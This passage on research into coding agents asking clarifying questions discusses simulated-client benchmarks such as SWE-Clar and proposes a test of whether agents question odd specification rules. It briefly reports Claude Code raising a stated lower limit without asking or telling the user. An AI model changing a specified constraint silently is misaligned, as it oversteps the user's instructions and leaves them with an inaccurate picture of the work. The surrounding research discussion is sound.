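*SWE-Clar* (2026) gives an agent the role of a freelancer who can question a simulated client before writing code. Its prompt states that existing code's behavior is evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants. This could help when a request differs from a familiar task in one crucial detail, because an agent may otherwise assume that a new feature should follow the old rule. But the prompt also instructs the agent not to keep asking about established facts, and an agent might reasonably treat a rule in the specification as an established fact.

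How much a question burdens the user depends partly on whether they can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this for software tasks with missing information, where the agent can question a simulated user once before it starts. When a rule seems odd, a question about a concrete case should be easy to answer. The historian can probably say whether 1900 should count as a leap year, but may not know which library function to use.

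An agent also needs a reason to ask. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) cites evidence from an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, that prompting a model to ask when uncertain can improve its results on coding tasks. That won't help if the model has overlooked the odd detail or is sure it's a mistake. In the gravitational-wave comparison, for example, Claude Code raised a stated lower limit without asking or telling the user.

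No published study seems to have measured how often coding agents ask about or flag an odd rule in a complete specification. Researchers could adapt a test that uses a simulated client to measure this. They would give the agent the same specification in every run, but the client would have intended the odd rule in some runs and written it by mistake in others. They would also include ordinary specifications to count unnecessary questions. Adding typos elsewhere in the text would show whether agents become more likely to suspect a slip, as Gibson's readers did when the surrounding sentences contained errors.
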